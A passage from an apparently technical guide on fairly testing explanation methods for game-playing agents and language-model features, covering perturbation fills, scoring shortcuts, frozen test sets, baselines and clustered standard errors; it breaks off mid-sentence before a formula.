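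A screen with a third of its pixels blacked out may be unlike anything in the network's training data. If the score falls, the picture may have lost something the network uses, or it may simply be strange, and the curve doesn't show which. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how strange such pictures are to an image classifier by their distance, in the network's activations, from the nearest ordinary image. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far outside the normal range, while about 80% of the deletion score came from pictures within it. For most fills, the classifier also confidently assigned a class to a picture made entirely of fill, which ideally would leave it undecided.

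A misleading map can also score well when a test uses strange inputs. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) describes maps from earlier work that selected the fewest pixels a network needed to keep classifying an image as a bird when noise replaced the rest. The selected pixels formed a bird's head that was not in the photograph, and the maps did very well on the test because they had created this feature. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) builds maps by directly optimising measures such as deletion and insertion, so a good score on those measures is weak evidence that such a map is better than one built without them.

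A test can favour a method even if no one optimised the method for that test. An occlusion map, like the black map above, comes from covering patches with a colour and recording the change in score. A deletion test with the same colour does almost the same thing. Picard and colleagues proved that, even for linear targets, the way the tester alters pixels determines which method scores best. Occlusion maps and several others that take the pixel's current value into account get the best deletion scores when the tester replaces pixels with zeros, while maps based on the gradient alone do best when the tester adds uniform noise instead.

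### The Atari comparison

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran into this problem in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods that make saliency maps by altering the screen. They left out the deletion test because it was too similar to how these methods work. Their insertion test used 1,000 states per game and uncovered 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the input, at each step. They covered the remaining pixels with black in one version of the test and with random noise in the other.

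They also measured two outputs, the *q-value* and the *advantage*. An agent of this type estimates a q-value for each action, which is the future reward expected after taking that action. A high q-value may only mean that the game is going well. The advantage is the chosen action's q-value minus the average q-value of all the actions, so it isolates what is specific to that action.

The table shows the q-value results for two occlusion maps that differ only in patch colour, and for a map of random values. The results are relative to the agent's output on the untouched screen, and higher is better.

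| Game | Test fill | Black occlusion map | Gray occlusion map | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | noise | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite | black | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite | noise | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders | black | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders | noise | −0.70 | 0.07 | −1.10 |
| Breakout | black | 3.16 | 1.99 | 2.13 |
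| Breakout | noise | −0.72 | −0.83 | −2.21 |

In three of the four games, the black map does better with the black fill and the gray map does better with noise, probably because uniform noise averages out to mid-gray. Breakout is the exception, though its two noise scores are too close to mean much. In Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, the worse map in each test also does worse than random values. Anyone who ran only the black test on Ms. Pac-Man would conclude that black patches are almost ten times as good as gray ones. Scores also vary widely between states, and the 3.08 for Ms. Pac-Man has a standard deviation of 3.2.

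SARFA, a method designed to pick out what matters for one particular action, showed the same pattern on the advantage. In Ms. Pac-Man, the version with black circles scored 1.70 with the black fill and −0.74 with noise, while the version with blurred circles scored 0.23 and 1.12. The blurred version suited the noise test instead, although blurring is supposed to make a map less dependent on the choice of colour.

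The choice of output also mattered. Occlusion maps did best on the q-value and SARFA on the advantage. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined for Ms. Pac-Man highlighted the points display, while maps from the other methods often did. This difference makes sense because the points show how well the game is going but aren't needed to choose a direction.

Huber and colleagues tuned the methods by trying 4,918 combinations of settings and judging each on its average over both fills and both outputs. Even so, no method did well on all four versions of the test. RISE, which covers the screen with many random masks, came closest, but it did much worse than a method whose settings suited the version in question.

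In an extended version of the paper, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) conclude that the maps show different things. Ms. Pac-Man has a black background, so painting an object black effectively removes it from the game. SARFA with black circles therefore shows which objects' presence mattered for the choice of action. This interpretation is sensible, and it suggests choosing the fill color by its effect in the game, since painting an object black would not remove it from a game with a bright background.

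### XRL-Bench

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) turned such tests into a standard software package in *XRL-Bench*. It covers Lunar Lander, Cart Pole, Flappy Bird, Breakout, Pong and a commercial basketball game. The agent sees pictures in Breakout and Pong. In the other four games it receives a list of numbers, ranging in length from 4 in Cart Pole to 520 in the basketball game. The researchers compared seven methods, including their own, TabularSHAP, on those four games. TabularSHAP fits an ensemble of decision trees to the agent's recorded actions and then explains the trees.

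All four fidelity tests use the explanation to determine which features to alter. Two of them set features to zero. Zeroing the features a method ranks highest should change the agent's choice, and zeroing the lowest-ranked ones should not. The other two add a little random noise to the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked features and measure how much the agent's output changes.

On the four games with numeric inputs, TabularSHAP had the best result in 7 of 8 comparisons that replaced features with zero, but in only 1 of 8 that added noise. In Cart Pole, it came first on both zero tests and sixth of seven when noise was added to its highest-ranked features. Xiong and colleagues blame the noise tests, arguing that small disturbances lack a solid theoretical basis and have erratic effects. But replacing a number with zero is also a disturbance, and often a larger one. In Cart Pole, zero represents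 a centred cart or an upright pole, approximately where every episode begins, rather than a missing value. The results support the claim that TabularSHAP is good at finding features whose replacement with zero changes the agent's choice, which is narrower than a claim about fidelity in general.

The scoring rule gave some methods a further advantage. A feature that counts against the chosen action can have a negative importance value, so features can be ranked by value or by absolute value. Xiong and colleagues scored every method both ways and kept the better result. SARFA and one other method produce only positive values, so their two rankings are identical and they effectively had one attempt, while the other five methods had two. Choosing one ranking rule in advance would have avoided this.

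In later work on image classifiers, Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 kinds of map on over 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion ranking changed substantially with the fill. Combining deletion and insertion had been proposed as a way to stabilise the ranking, but it did not fully do so when they tried more methods and fills. Insertion rankings were steadier, but the researchers think this is because maps score well on insertion mostly by quickly making a strange picture look normal again.

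None of the existing fills they tested both removed the information and kept the pictures close to normal ones, so they designed a fill for each network. It is an image that drives the activations in the network's second-to-last layer toward zero, and it improved the trade-off between the two aims. It also suits a comparison of methods because none of the usual maps are made with it. But the fill depends on the network, so two different targets can't share the same one.

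### Training the target on hidden information

Wäldchen and colleagues tried to make the altered inputs normal for the network by training it on them. They used Connect Four and hid only the colour of some pieces. The network receives the board as three grids, which mark red pieces, blue pieces and empty squares. To hide a piece's colour, they delete the piece from the red or blue grid but don't mark its square as empty. The input still shows which moves are legal, but not whose piece it is.

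They trained one network with full information, one with up to half the pieces' colours hidden, and one with up to all of them hidden. The share of hidden colours varied at random from turn to turn. They then used the second network to compare saliency methods in a tournament. On each turn, a method explained the move the network would make on the full board. The network then received the colours of only the 50% of pieces that the method ranked highest, and chose its move from that input. A different method did the same for the other side, and each pair of methods played 1,000 games.

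DeepShap, Guided Backpropagation and a method that directly optimises the selection of pieces did best, at about the same level. Plain gradients and two related methods formed a weaker group, and SmoothGrad came last. The methods still produced different partial boards, but all were of a kind the network was trained on, so unfamiliar inputs no longer explain the results.

Training with hidden colours weakened the network's play. Against an opponent that simulated 1,000 games before each move, the network trained on full boards won 93.6% of the time, the one trained with up to half the colours hidden won 66.0%, and the one trained with up to all of them hidden won 46.9%. The remedy is therefore unsuitable for explaining an existing network, because the tester would have to train a new one, which would play differently, and the maps would explain the new one.

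Training the network on partial boards wasn't always enough, either. When more than half the colours were missing, the third network's output was essentially random in many positions. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that the best move is ill-defined when so little is visible, so the network had no clear answer to learn. They propose using networks that estimate the value of a position, since "about even" is a reasonable answer when little is known.

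The tournament can also reward a method for the wrong reason. The direct optimiser often picked pieces that suggested the right move for a different reason from the real one, and such pieces still help the network win. Each pair of methods plays its own games, so the positions differ as well as the hidden colours. Surrogates that generate their own states have the same problem.

### Descriptions of features in language models

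A related problem arises when a tester compares two sparse autoencoders using written descriptions of their features. The features are part of the explanations, so if the tester scores each description on texts that strongly activate its feature, the test texts differ between the two autoencoders.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) traces the usual procedure to Bills and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 for neurons in language models. One language model writes a description of what activates a neuron. Another, the *simulator*, reads only the description and predicts how active the neuron is on each token of some test texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity over all the tokens together.

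The choice of texts affects which errors the score can detect. Suppose a feature responds strongly to "knight" in articles about chess and weakly to the same word in history books. Its most strongly activating texts are all about chess, so the description "chess pieces" scores well on them. Random texts could reveal the weaker responses, as well as texts about rooks and bishops where the description wrongly predicts activity. But if the feature responds in only one text in a thousand, a sample of 20 random texts has about a 2% chance of containing any response, and without one the correlation can't be calculated. Bills and colleagues mixed strongly activating texts with random ones.

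Mixing them makes a new shortcut possible. The feature is much more active in one group of texts than in the other, so a simulator gains a good deal just by telling the groups apart. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the averages, weighted by text length. $B$ is the share of the variation in actual activity that lies between texts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that outputs each text's true average for every token in it scores $\sqrt{B}$.

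On 400 neurons from the published data of Bills and colleagues, $\sqrt{B}$ averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. The files list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. A rule that ignores the description and predicts activity throughout those five texts and none elsewhere scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. This makes GPT-4's score look much less impressive, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 exploited the order of the texts, which it did not see.

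The split also shows where one simulator's lead over another comes from. Chen ran Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, on the same 400 neurons. It scored 0.197 and led GPT-4 by 0.037. Only 0.010 of that lead came from predicting which tokens within a text activate the neuron, and the other 0.027 from telling texts apart.

### Shortcuts in the test data

In a second common test, *fuzzing*, a language model reads a description and a text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Neuronpedia, a website that collects language model features, stores the results of many of these tests. Chen drew 500 random features of GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored runs. The texts that activate these features are mostly 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest response is on the middle token.

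This makes the answer easy to guess. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the descriptions. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers on positive and negative examples, so random guessing gives 0.5.) Another rule used only the number of marked tokens, which was usually larger in the negative examples, and reached 0.969.

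The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the website's code and had to infer which version it used. If the marks in the negative examples were instead at random positions, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead would no longer be statistically clear. The result for the rule based on the number of marks is more secure because it doesn't depend on those positions.

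Chen also derived how well any rule of this kind can do. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks in positive and negative examples, the highest balanced accuracy that the marks alone allow is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

where TV is the total variation distance, which also limited how far a change of states could move the gap between two methods. When the two distributions are identical, the distance is 0 and the marks are useless for guessing. A tester can achieve this by copying the marks from random positive examples onto the negative ones, though Chen did not build such a set.

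It is less clear whether shortcuts of this kind change rankings. For 49 features, Chen compared Jev's scores on the stored texts with its scores on 64-token excerpts from ordinary web pages, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. The average score dropped from 0.478 to 0.331, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.732, so Chen's preregistered test did not show that the shortcut reordered the features. The drop in the average may have other causes, because the two sets of texts also differ in length and composition. With only 49 features and one scoring model, the test could easily have missed a partial reordering.

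A model trained on the stored texts depended on them much more. Chen trained a small network to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same network trained without descriptions scored 0.438, which is 83% as high. On the web excerpts, the version with descriptions scored only 0.193. A scorer trained on such data may therefore rely mostly on where the peak usually falls.

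These scores are easier to interpret alongside two controls, the best rule that ignores the description and the same scorer with the descriptions shuffled among features. On the web excerpts, the best fixed position for the peak scored 0.015. Jev scored 0.013 with shuffled descriptions and 0.331 with the right ones, which is good evidence that it used them. It also matters whether the model that wrote the description was given the test texts. Chen found that in delphi, a widely used open-source program for this work, 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature had also gone to that model.

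### Fixing the altered inputs in advance

The simplest way to keep a test's inputs from depending on the explanation is to choose the alterations before looking at any explanations. For each shared state, the tester draws a set of alterations, runs the target once on each altered state, and uses every explanation to predict the results. In the formula, $\nu_{s,e}$ becomes $\nu_s$.

In board games, a tester can alter a position without blanking any of it. In Connect Four, swapping a red piece with a blue one keeps the numbers balanced and can produce a position from a real game. A surrogate or a written explanation can then be used to predict the target's move on the altered board, which makes this an ordinary fidelity test with extra states. A saliency map can only be used to predict how much the score changes, so it needs a measure such as infidelity. For descriptions of features, the tester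 can draw one large pool of texts or board positions without reference to any autoencoder and score every feature on it. Rare features need a very large pool. If the tester has to add strongly activating texts, these should be scored separately from the original pool.

If a map highlights only a few pixels, most randomly chosen areas will miss them, so fixed alterations test those pixels poorly unless the tester samples a great many areas. The tester also still has to choose a fill, which can change which map does better. When the tester blackens the three parts of the screen in the jumping example, the black map predicts every change exactly and the gray map has a mean squared error of 12.7. When the tester paints them gray, the results reverse.

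A fill that neither method uses can still favor one of them. If the tester paints the parts white, the score rises by 5 for the left part, stays the same for the middle and falls by 6 for the right. The gray map's mean squared error is again 12.7, but the black map's is 50.7, because white is closer to gray than to black.

### Crossing every method with every alteration

If the test must follow each explanation's own ranking, as deletion does, or if nobody can justify choosing one fill over the others, the tester should run every method with every fill. For the jumping target, a short deletion test removes the two highest-ranked parts in turn and averages the total fall in score after each step. The test removes the left part first for the black map and the right part first for the gray map, then the middle part for both.

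| | Black fill | Gray fill |
|---|---|---|
| Black map | (5 + 9) / 2 = **7** | (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 |
| Gray map | (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 | (3 + 5) / 2 = **4** |
| Random order, on average | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Each map outperforms the other when tested with its own fill, but does worse than a random order when tested with the other fill. If each team had published only the result with its own fill, the black map would have appeared to lead by 7 to 4. That comparison is meaningless, partly because black can lower the score by 9 in total and gray by only 5. Averaging each row is misleading for the same reason. The black map would lead by 4 to 3 only because black causes larger changes.

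A tester can run such a comparison as follows:

1. List every alteration that any of the methods uses to make its explanations, and add at least one that none of them uses.
2. Treat versions of a method with different fills as separate methods, as with the two occlusion maps for Atari.
3. Include a random explanation, and for written descriptions also a shuffled one and the best rule that ignores the text.
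4. Name the main alteration before scoring anything, based on what people will use the explanation to claim.
5. Run every combination and publish the whole table.

If one method wins in every column, the choice among the tested alterations doesn't affect which method comes first. If the winner changes, as it does here, the tester can still say which map is better for a particular question. For example, the black map is better for showing what happens when an object disappears from a black background. Without such a question, there is no basis for preferring either map, and the tester should report no overall winner.

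## Scoring the shared states and estimating the uncertainty

After choosing a source of states, setting the budgets and deciding on any alterations, the tester has to build the list of states, score every method on it and estimate how much of the result could be due to chance.

### Building the frozen list

The tester should take these steps in order:

1. Generate complete episodes and record the seed and settings of each.
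2. Delete repeated games, and keep one copy of each repeated state.
3. Assign whole episodes at random either to the evidence, from which methods may learn, or to the test.
4. Delete from the test every state that any method has already seen, and delete it for all methods.
5. Freeze the list, including the target's action in each state, and publish a fingerprint of the file.
6. Run every method on every state.
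7. Count failures to answer by a rule written down before step 6.

A hundred recorded chess games contain the opening position a hundred times, so without step 2 a method could earn a hundred points for one prediction. Two states are duplicates only if they are identical for the target. Mirror images may not be duplicates. For example, the tic-tac-toe program from the first section takes the lowest-numbered free corner. With X on 5, it plays 1 whether O holds 4 or 6, so its replies to these mirror-image boards are not mirror images. Consecutive frames of a video game are nearly identical but not duplicates, so the tester can keep, say, every twentieth frame.

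Steps 2 and 4 also change the state distribution because they mostly remove common early-game positions. If the deleted states made up 40% of the recorded play, the score applies only to the other 60%, and the tester should report that share.

Step 3 splits the data by episode because states from one game have a lot in common. *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (2026) describes the same problem in health surveys, where a careless split can leak information about a cluster of respondents from the training data into the test data. Results within a cluster were barely correlated in those surveys, so there was little to leak, but states from one game are probably much more alike.

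The fingerprint in step 5 is a short code that a standard algorithm such as SHA-256 computes from a file. Changing a single state changes the code, so anyone who later receives the list can check that it is the original. The tester can publish the code immediately and hold back the list until all the methods have run.

A frozen list still allows corrections, but it makes them visible. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored three language models on nearly 1.2 million decisions in five small games with hidden information, such as Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. After seeing their first results, they corrected how they computed one score, applied the correction to everything and reported that 6 of 120 values had changed.

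The way missing answers are scored can decide which method ranks higher. Suppose one method answers in 1,600 of 2,000 states and is right in 1,400. It scores 87.5% if the tester ignores the missing answers and 70% if they count as errors. A second method that answers in every state and is right in 1,500 scores 75%. Counting missing answers as errors is safer, because ignoring them favours methods that give no answer in difficult states. The results should also include the number of missing answers.

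Sometimes a method can't be scored because of a problem with the test. Kingston and colleagues withheld 57 of 180 scores for the models' stated beliefs and gave a reason each time. The most common reason was that the model was never given two different states while playing from the same side, so nobody could check whether its answers depended on the state.

### Exact match, graded distance and ties

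Exact match works well when a game has a few distinct moves. But if the target raises by 100 chips, exact match counts predictions of 95 and 10 as equally wrong, while a graded distance would score 95 as closer. RevengeBench (Rahmani et al.) uses continuous distances of this kind.

Graded distances can give high scores to useless predictions. Suppose a driving program swerves fully left around an obstacle in half of the test states and fully right in the other half. Full left is 0, straight ahead is 0.5 and full right is 1. An explanation that always predicts "straight ahead" has a squared distance of 0.25 in each state and scores 75%, although the program never drives straight ahead in these states. Always predicting "left" scores 50%. If the distance isn't squared, both score 50%.

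When several moves are equally good, fidelity still depends on which one the program plays. Suppose X holds 5 and O holds 2 in tic-tac-toe. All four corners lead to a forced win for X, but the program always plays 1. One explanation gives this rule exactly, and another says only that the program takes a free corner. If the tester accepts any equally good move, both get full marks. The vaguer explanation should instead get a quarter of a point, the average score for guessing among the four corners.

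If the target picked a corner at random, no explanation could predict its move more than a quarter of the time. The tester should then compare probabilities, for example by using one minus the total variation distance as the score. The vaguer explanation, read as equal odds for the four corners, would score 100%, and the one that always predicts 1 would score 25%. Kingston and colleagues chose the total variation distance over the Kullback–Leibler divergence because the divergence becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the other. Adding a small constant to every probability avoids this, but the score then depends on the constant.

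A test may still have a good reason to accept several actions. Kingston and colleagues checked how often a model's action was a best response to the belief it had stated about the opponent's hidden cards or dice. They first treated actions as tied if their values differed by at most a millionth of a payoff unit, then raised this tolerance to 0.01. In Liar's Dice, the change raised Mistral's agreement from 18% to 43%, but it also raised agreement for random actions from 11% to 22%. The tester therefore has to fix the tolerance in advance and apply it to random play too.

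### Why a constant guess can score 70%

Suppose the target in a platform game runs right in 70% of the test states. The explanation "it always runs right" then has a fidelity of 70%, although it gives no information about when the target does anything else. Anglin (2026) similarly warns in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that a text classifier can be highly accurate without ever finding a rare category.

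A constant guess can score higher than the method being tested. *CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) presents an advisor for the bluffing game Coup that recommends when to challenge an opponent's claim. Its recommendations matched the better outcome in 56.9% of decisions, while never challenging matched it in 81.9%, because most claims in the simulated games were true. Huynh sensibly doesn't conclude that players should never challenge, but without that baseline, readers might have taken 56.9% for a modest success.

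The score of such a trivial rule is a *floor*, and the tester can rescale every method's score against it:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

A rescaled score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the method only matched the floor (the score of the best trivial rule), and a negative score means it did worse than the floor. With a floor of 70%, methods that score 80% and 77% have rescaled scores of 0.33 and 0.23. With a floor of 10%, their rescaled scores would be 0.78 and 0.74. The order stays the same as long as both methods use the same floor.

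*Cohen's kappa*, which Anglin lists among the usual summary measures, has the same form but gives each method its own floor, the agreement expected by chance given how often the method predicts each action. Suppose the 80% method predicts "right" in 90% of states and the 77% method does so in 70%. With two possible actions, the chance agreements are 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 and 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is then 0.41 for the first method and 0.45 for the second, so the order reverses. Kappa can help reveal that a method predicts the common action too often, but a shared floor is better for ranking methods.

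### Choosing the floor

A tester can find the floor by running trivial agents through the same software as everything else. Depending on the measure, Kingston and colleagues either did this or scored a trivial rule on the same decisions. They scored agents rather than explanations, but the floors work the same way.

One of their measures is the distance between a model's stated belief about the opponent's hidden state and the correct belief, computed for an opponent who plays a near-perfect strategy. Lower is better. The model is compared with two trivial agents, one that always gives equal probability to every possibility and one that starts with the correct belief and never updates it. The last two columns show the rescaled score, which is how much of the distance from each trivial agent to the correct belief the model closes.

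| Model | Model's distance | Equal odds | Never updates | Rescaled, equal odds | Rescaled, never updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.250 | 0.353 | 0.175 | 0.29 | −0.43 |
| OLMo | 0.283 | 0.349 | 0.180 | 0.19 | −0.57 |
| Mistral | 0.288 | 0.342 | 0.167 | 0.16 | −0.73 |

All three models appear to have learned something about the opponent when compared with equal odds, but they score worse than the agent that never updates, so they would have done better by ignoring every move. For a fidelity test, the tester should try several trivial rules, such as choosing the most common action, choosing a random legal move or repeating the previous action, and use the one that scores highest on the evidence episodes as the baseline.

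Floors also differ between games. A random action was a best response to Qwen's stated belief 50% of the time in Kuhn poker and 14% of the time in Liar's Dice. Qwen's own actions agreed with its stated beliefs 63% of the time in Kuhn poker and 44% in Liar's Dice. The raw score is higher in Kuhn poker, but the score rescaled against the floor is higher in Liar's Dice (0.35 versus 0.26).

An agent that should score well is just as useful for checking a measure. Kingston and colleagues measured whether agents adapt to an opponent by comparing their first thousand hands with their second thousand. They then tested an agent designed to adapt. Against an opponent that always bets in Kuhn poker, its average reward rose from 0.14 in the first hundred hands to 0.34 afterwards. But most of that improvement came within the first thousand hands, so the measure showed little of it. In 18 of 20 combinations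 of game and opponent, the measured change was within 0.04 of zero. A low result therefore doesn't show that an agent fails to adapt.

### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, turned this kind of check into a number. The *diagnosticity* of a score $F$ is the probability that it prefers the better of two explanations:

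$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that $F$ is higher for $u$ than for $v$. To estimate diagnosticity, a tester collects pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful and counts how often $F$ is higher for that one. A random score would be right half the time.

The difficulty is knowing which explanation is better. Chan and colleagues paired maps from standard methods with maps of random numbers, because random numbers have nothing to do with the model. They proved that if the standard method's map is the better one in each pair with a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the diagnosticity measured from those pairs is off by less than $\varepsilon$. Chan and colleagues then compared six scores for text classifiers on both diagnosticity and the amount of computation required, and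 comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best overall.

However, beating random numbers is an easy test, and a score that passes it may still fail to distinguish between two serious explanations. The pairs can also favour certain scores, because one of the standard methods deletes words much as comprehensiveness does.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made harder pairs by editing language models. They edited one copy to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so the explanation that fits one copy is wrong for the other. All seven scores they tested often failed to beat a random baseline.

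Such pairs are easy to build for game-playing programs with known rules. For the tic-tac-toe program, one surrogate can have all the program's rules and another can lack the blocking rule. On the five states in the first section, fidelity is 100% for the complete surrogate and 80% for the other, so the score ranks them correctly. On the 72 boards with one X and one O, where the blocking rule never applies, both score 100%. Diagnosticity depends on the states as well as the formula, so the tester should measure it on states from the same source as the frozen list. If a score often ranks the worse explanation higher on those states, adding more of them won't correct the ranking.

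### One paired comparison

Suppose methods X and Y run on the same 2,000 states, with these results:

| | Y right | Y wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X right** | 75% | 5% | 80% |
| **X wrong** | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| **Total** | 77% | 23% | 100% |

X leads by 3 points. To judge whether another sample of states could have erased that lead, the tester needs the lead's *standard error*, which is how much it would typically vary from sample to sample. We assume for now that the states are independent.

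In a paired comparison, each state gets a difference $d$. It is 1 if only X is right, −1 if only Y is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of $d$ is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. Since $d^2$ is 1 whenever exactly one method is right, the mean of $d^2$ is 0.07, and so

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = 0.07 - 0.03^2 = 0.0691 \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{0.0691/2000} = 0.0059$$

This is about 0.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 1.8 to 4.2 points.

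If each method had its own 2,000 states from the same source, the tester would have to add the variances of the two scores:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{separate}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.77 \times 0.23}{2000}} = 0.0130$$

The standard error is now 1.3 points and the interval runs from 0.5 to 5.5. Each method would need almost 9,800 states to match the precision of the paired test.

Pairing helps because a state that is hard for X is usually hard for Y too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general relation:

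$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

The covariance in the example is 0.75 − 0.80 × 0.77 = 0.134, which reduces the variance from 0.337 to 0.069. The reduction may be smaller in real comparisons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models and found that the paired variance was usually close to the variance of a single model's score. In this example, that variance would be 0.16, which gives a standard error of 0.9 points.

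### States from the same episode

The 2,000 states are not independent if they come from 100 episodes of 20 states each, because a method that misidentifies the target's opening plan may be wrong in most states of one episode and in few of another.

The *within-episode correlation* $\rho$ measures this. It is 0 if two states from one episode are no more alike in their results than any other two, and 1 if all the results within an episode are the same. With $m$ states per episode and a variance of $\sigma^2$ for each result, the sum of the results in one episode has the variance

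$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

The first term is what independent states would give, and the second comes from the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of states. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. With 20 states per episode and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 2,000 states carry about as much information as 417 independent ones.

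Standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect, here 2.19:

| | Independent states | 20 states per episode, $\rho = 0.2$ | 95% interval for X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 to 5.5 |
| Separate sets | 1.3 | 2.8 | −2.6 to 8.6 |

The paired test still shows a lead for X, but with separate sets of states, the same 3-point lead could easily be due to chance. Effects of this size are common. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the standard error was about three times as large after accounting for questions that share a passage.

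Using 4.8 in both rows assumes the correlation $\rho$ is the same in both, but it may differ. The paired row depends on the correlation of the differences $d$, while the row for separate sets depends on the correlation of each method's own results. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which compares ways to give feedback on computer code, computes $\rho$ from the paired differences.

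If some games are hard for both methods, that difficulty cancels out when their scores are subtracted. With $\rho = 0.05$, the paired standard error is 0.8 points. But if X does better on one style of game and Y on another, the differences may be more strongly correlated than the scores. With $\rho = 0.4$, the standard error is 1.7 points, and X's lead is no longer clear.

*Who Gets Named* (2026) studied four language models' answers to 120 prompts, with twenty answers per prompt. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9. That factor is right for the overall rate, but using it to compare models would adjust the uncertainty in the wrong direction, because all four models answered every prompt. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) makes the wider point that the effective sample size depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. In one experiment,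 the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and 621 for estimating a 95th percentile.

### Resampling by episode

The tester doesn't have to estimate $\rho$ at all. Miller's formula for paired, clustered data works directly from the differences:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_{i} - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

For each episode $c$, the tester subtracts the overall mean difference $\bar d$ from each state's difference and adds up the results. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squares of these totals, divided by the number of states, $n$. It is large when the deviations within an episode tend to have the same sign, because the totals are then large.

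A *bootstrap* gives a similar answer by simulation and also works for scores with no simple formula:

1. Draw 100 episodes at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every state in each drawn episode, with both methods' results.
3. Compute the difference between the two scores.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Drawing whole episodes with both results kept together preserves the correlation as well as the pairing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can handle paired and clustered results.

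These methods need a reasonable number of episodes. The multiplier of 1.96 should be 1.98 with 100 episodes, a negligible difference, but 2.26 with ten. Anglin found in simulations that accurate intervals required both this adjustment and the smaller effective sample size. The simplest bootstrap was among the least accurate methods for small samples and for scores near 100%.

The formula for the design effect also helps in planning how many episodes to sample and how many states to take from each. If the correlation stayed at 0.2, doubling the test to 40 states from each of the same 100 episodes would reduce the paired standard error only from 1.29 to 1.23 points, and no number of states from those episodes could bring it below 1.18. Taking 5 states from each of 400 episodes would reduce the standard error to 0.79 points while keeping the total at 2,000 states.

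### Variation across targets, games and runs

A narrow interval for one target is weak evidence about results on another. X may suit a network that relies on a few simple rules, while Y may suit one that plans ahead. Methods that involve chance also produce different explanations of the same target between runs. An unlucky run affects the predictions in many states at once, so testing its explanation on more states only measures that explanation's flaws more precisely.

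Wang makes a related distinction for language models between noise from the choice of questions and noise from a model's varying answers to the same question. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the second kind. In an example by Miller with right-or-wrong answers and evenly spread difficulty, averaging four answers per question halves the variance, and averaging more can remove at most two thirds of it. Repeated answers help when the same reader makes different predictions from one written explanation. To measure variation in the method, the tester has to produce the explanation again from the start.

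Suppose a study covers $T$ targets with $R$ runs of each method per target. Let $\tau$ be the spread of the true lead across targets, $\omega$ the spread across runs, and $s$ the standard error from the choice of states for one target. If the targets are independent and all runs on one target use the same states, the standard error of the average lead is

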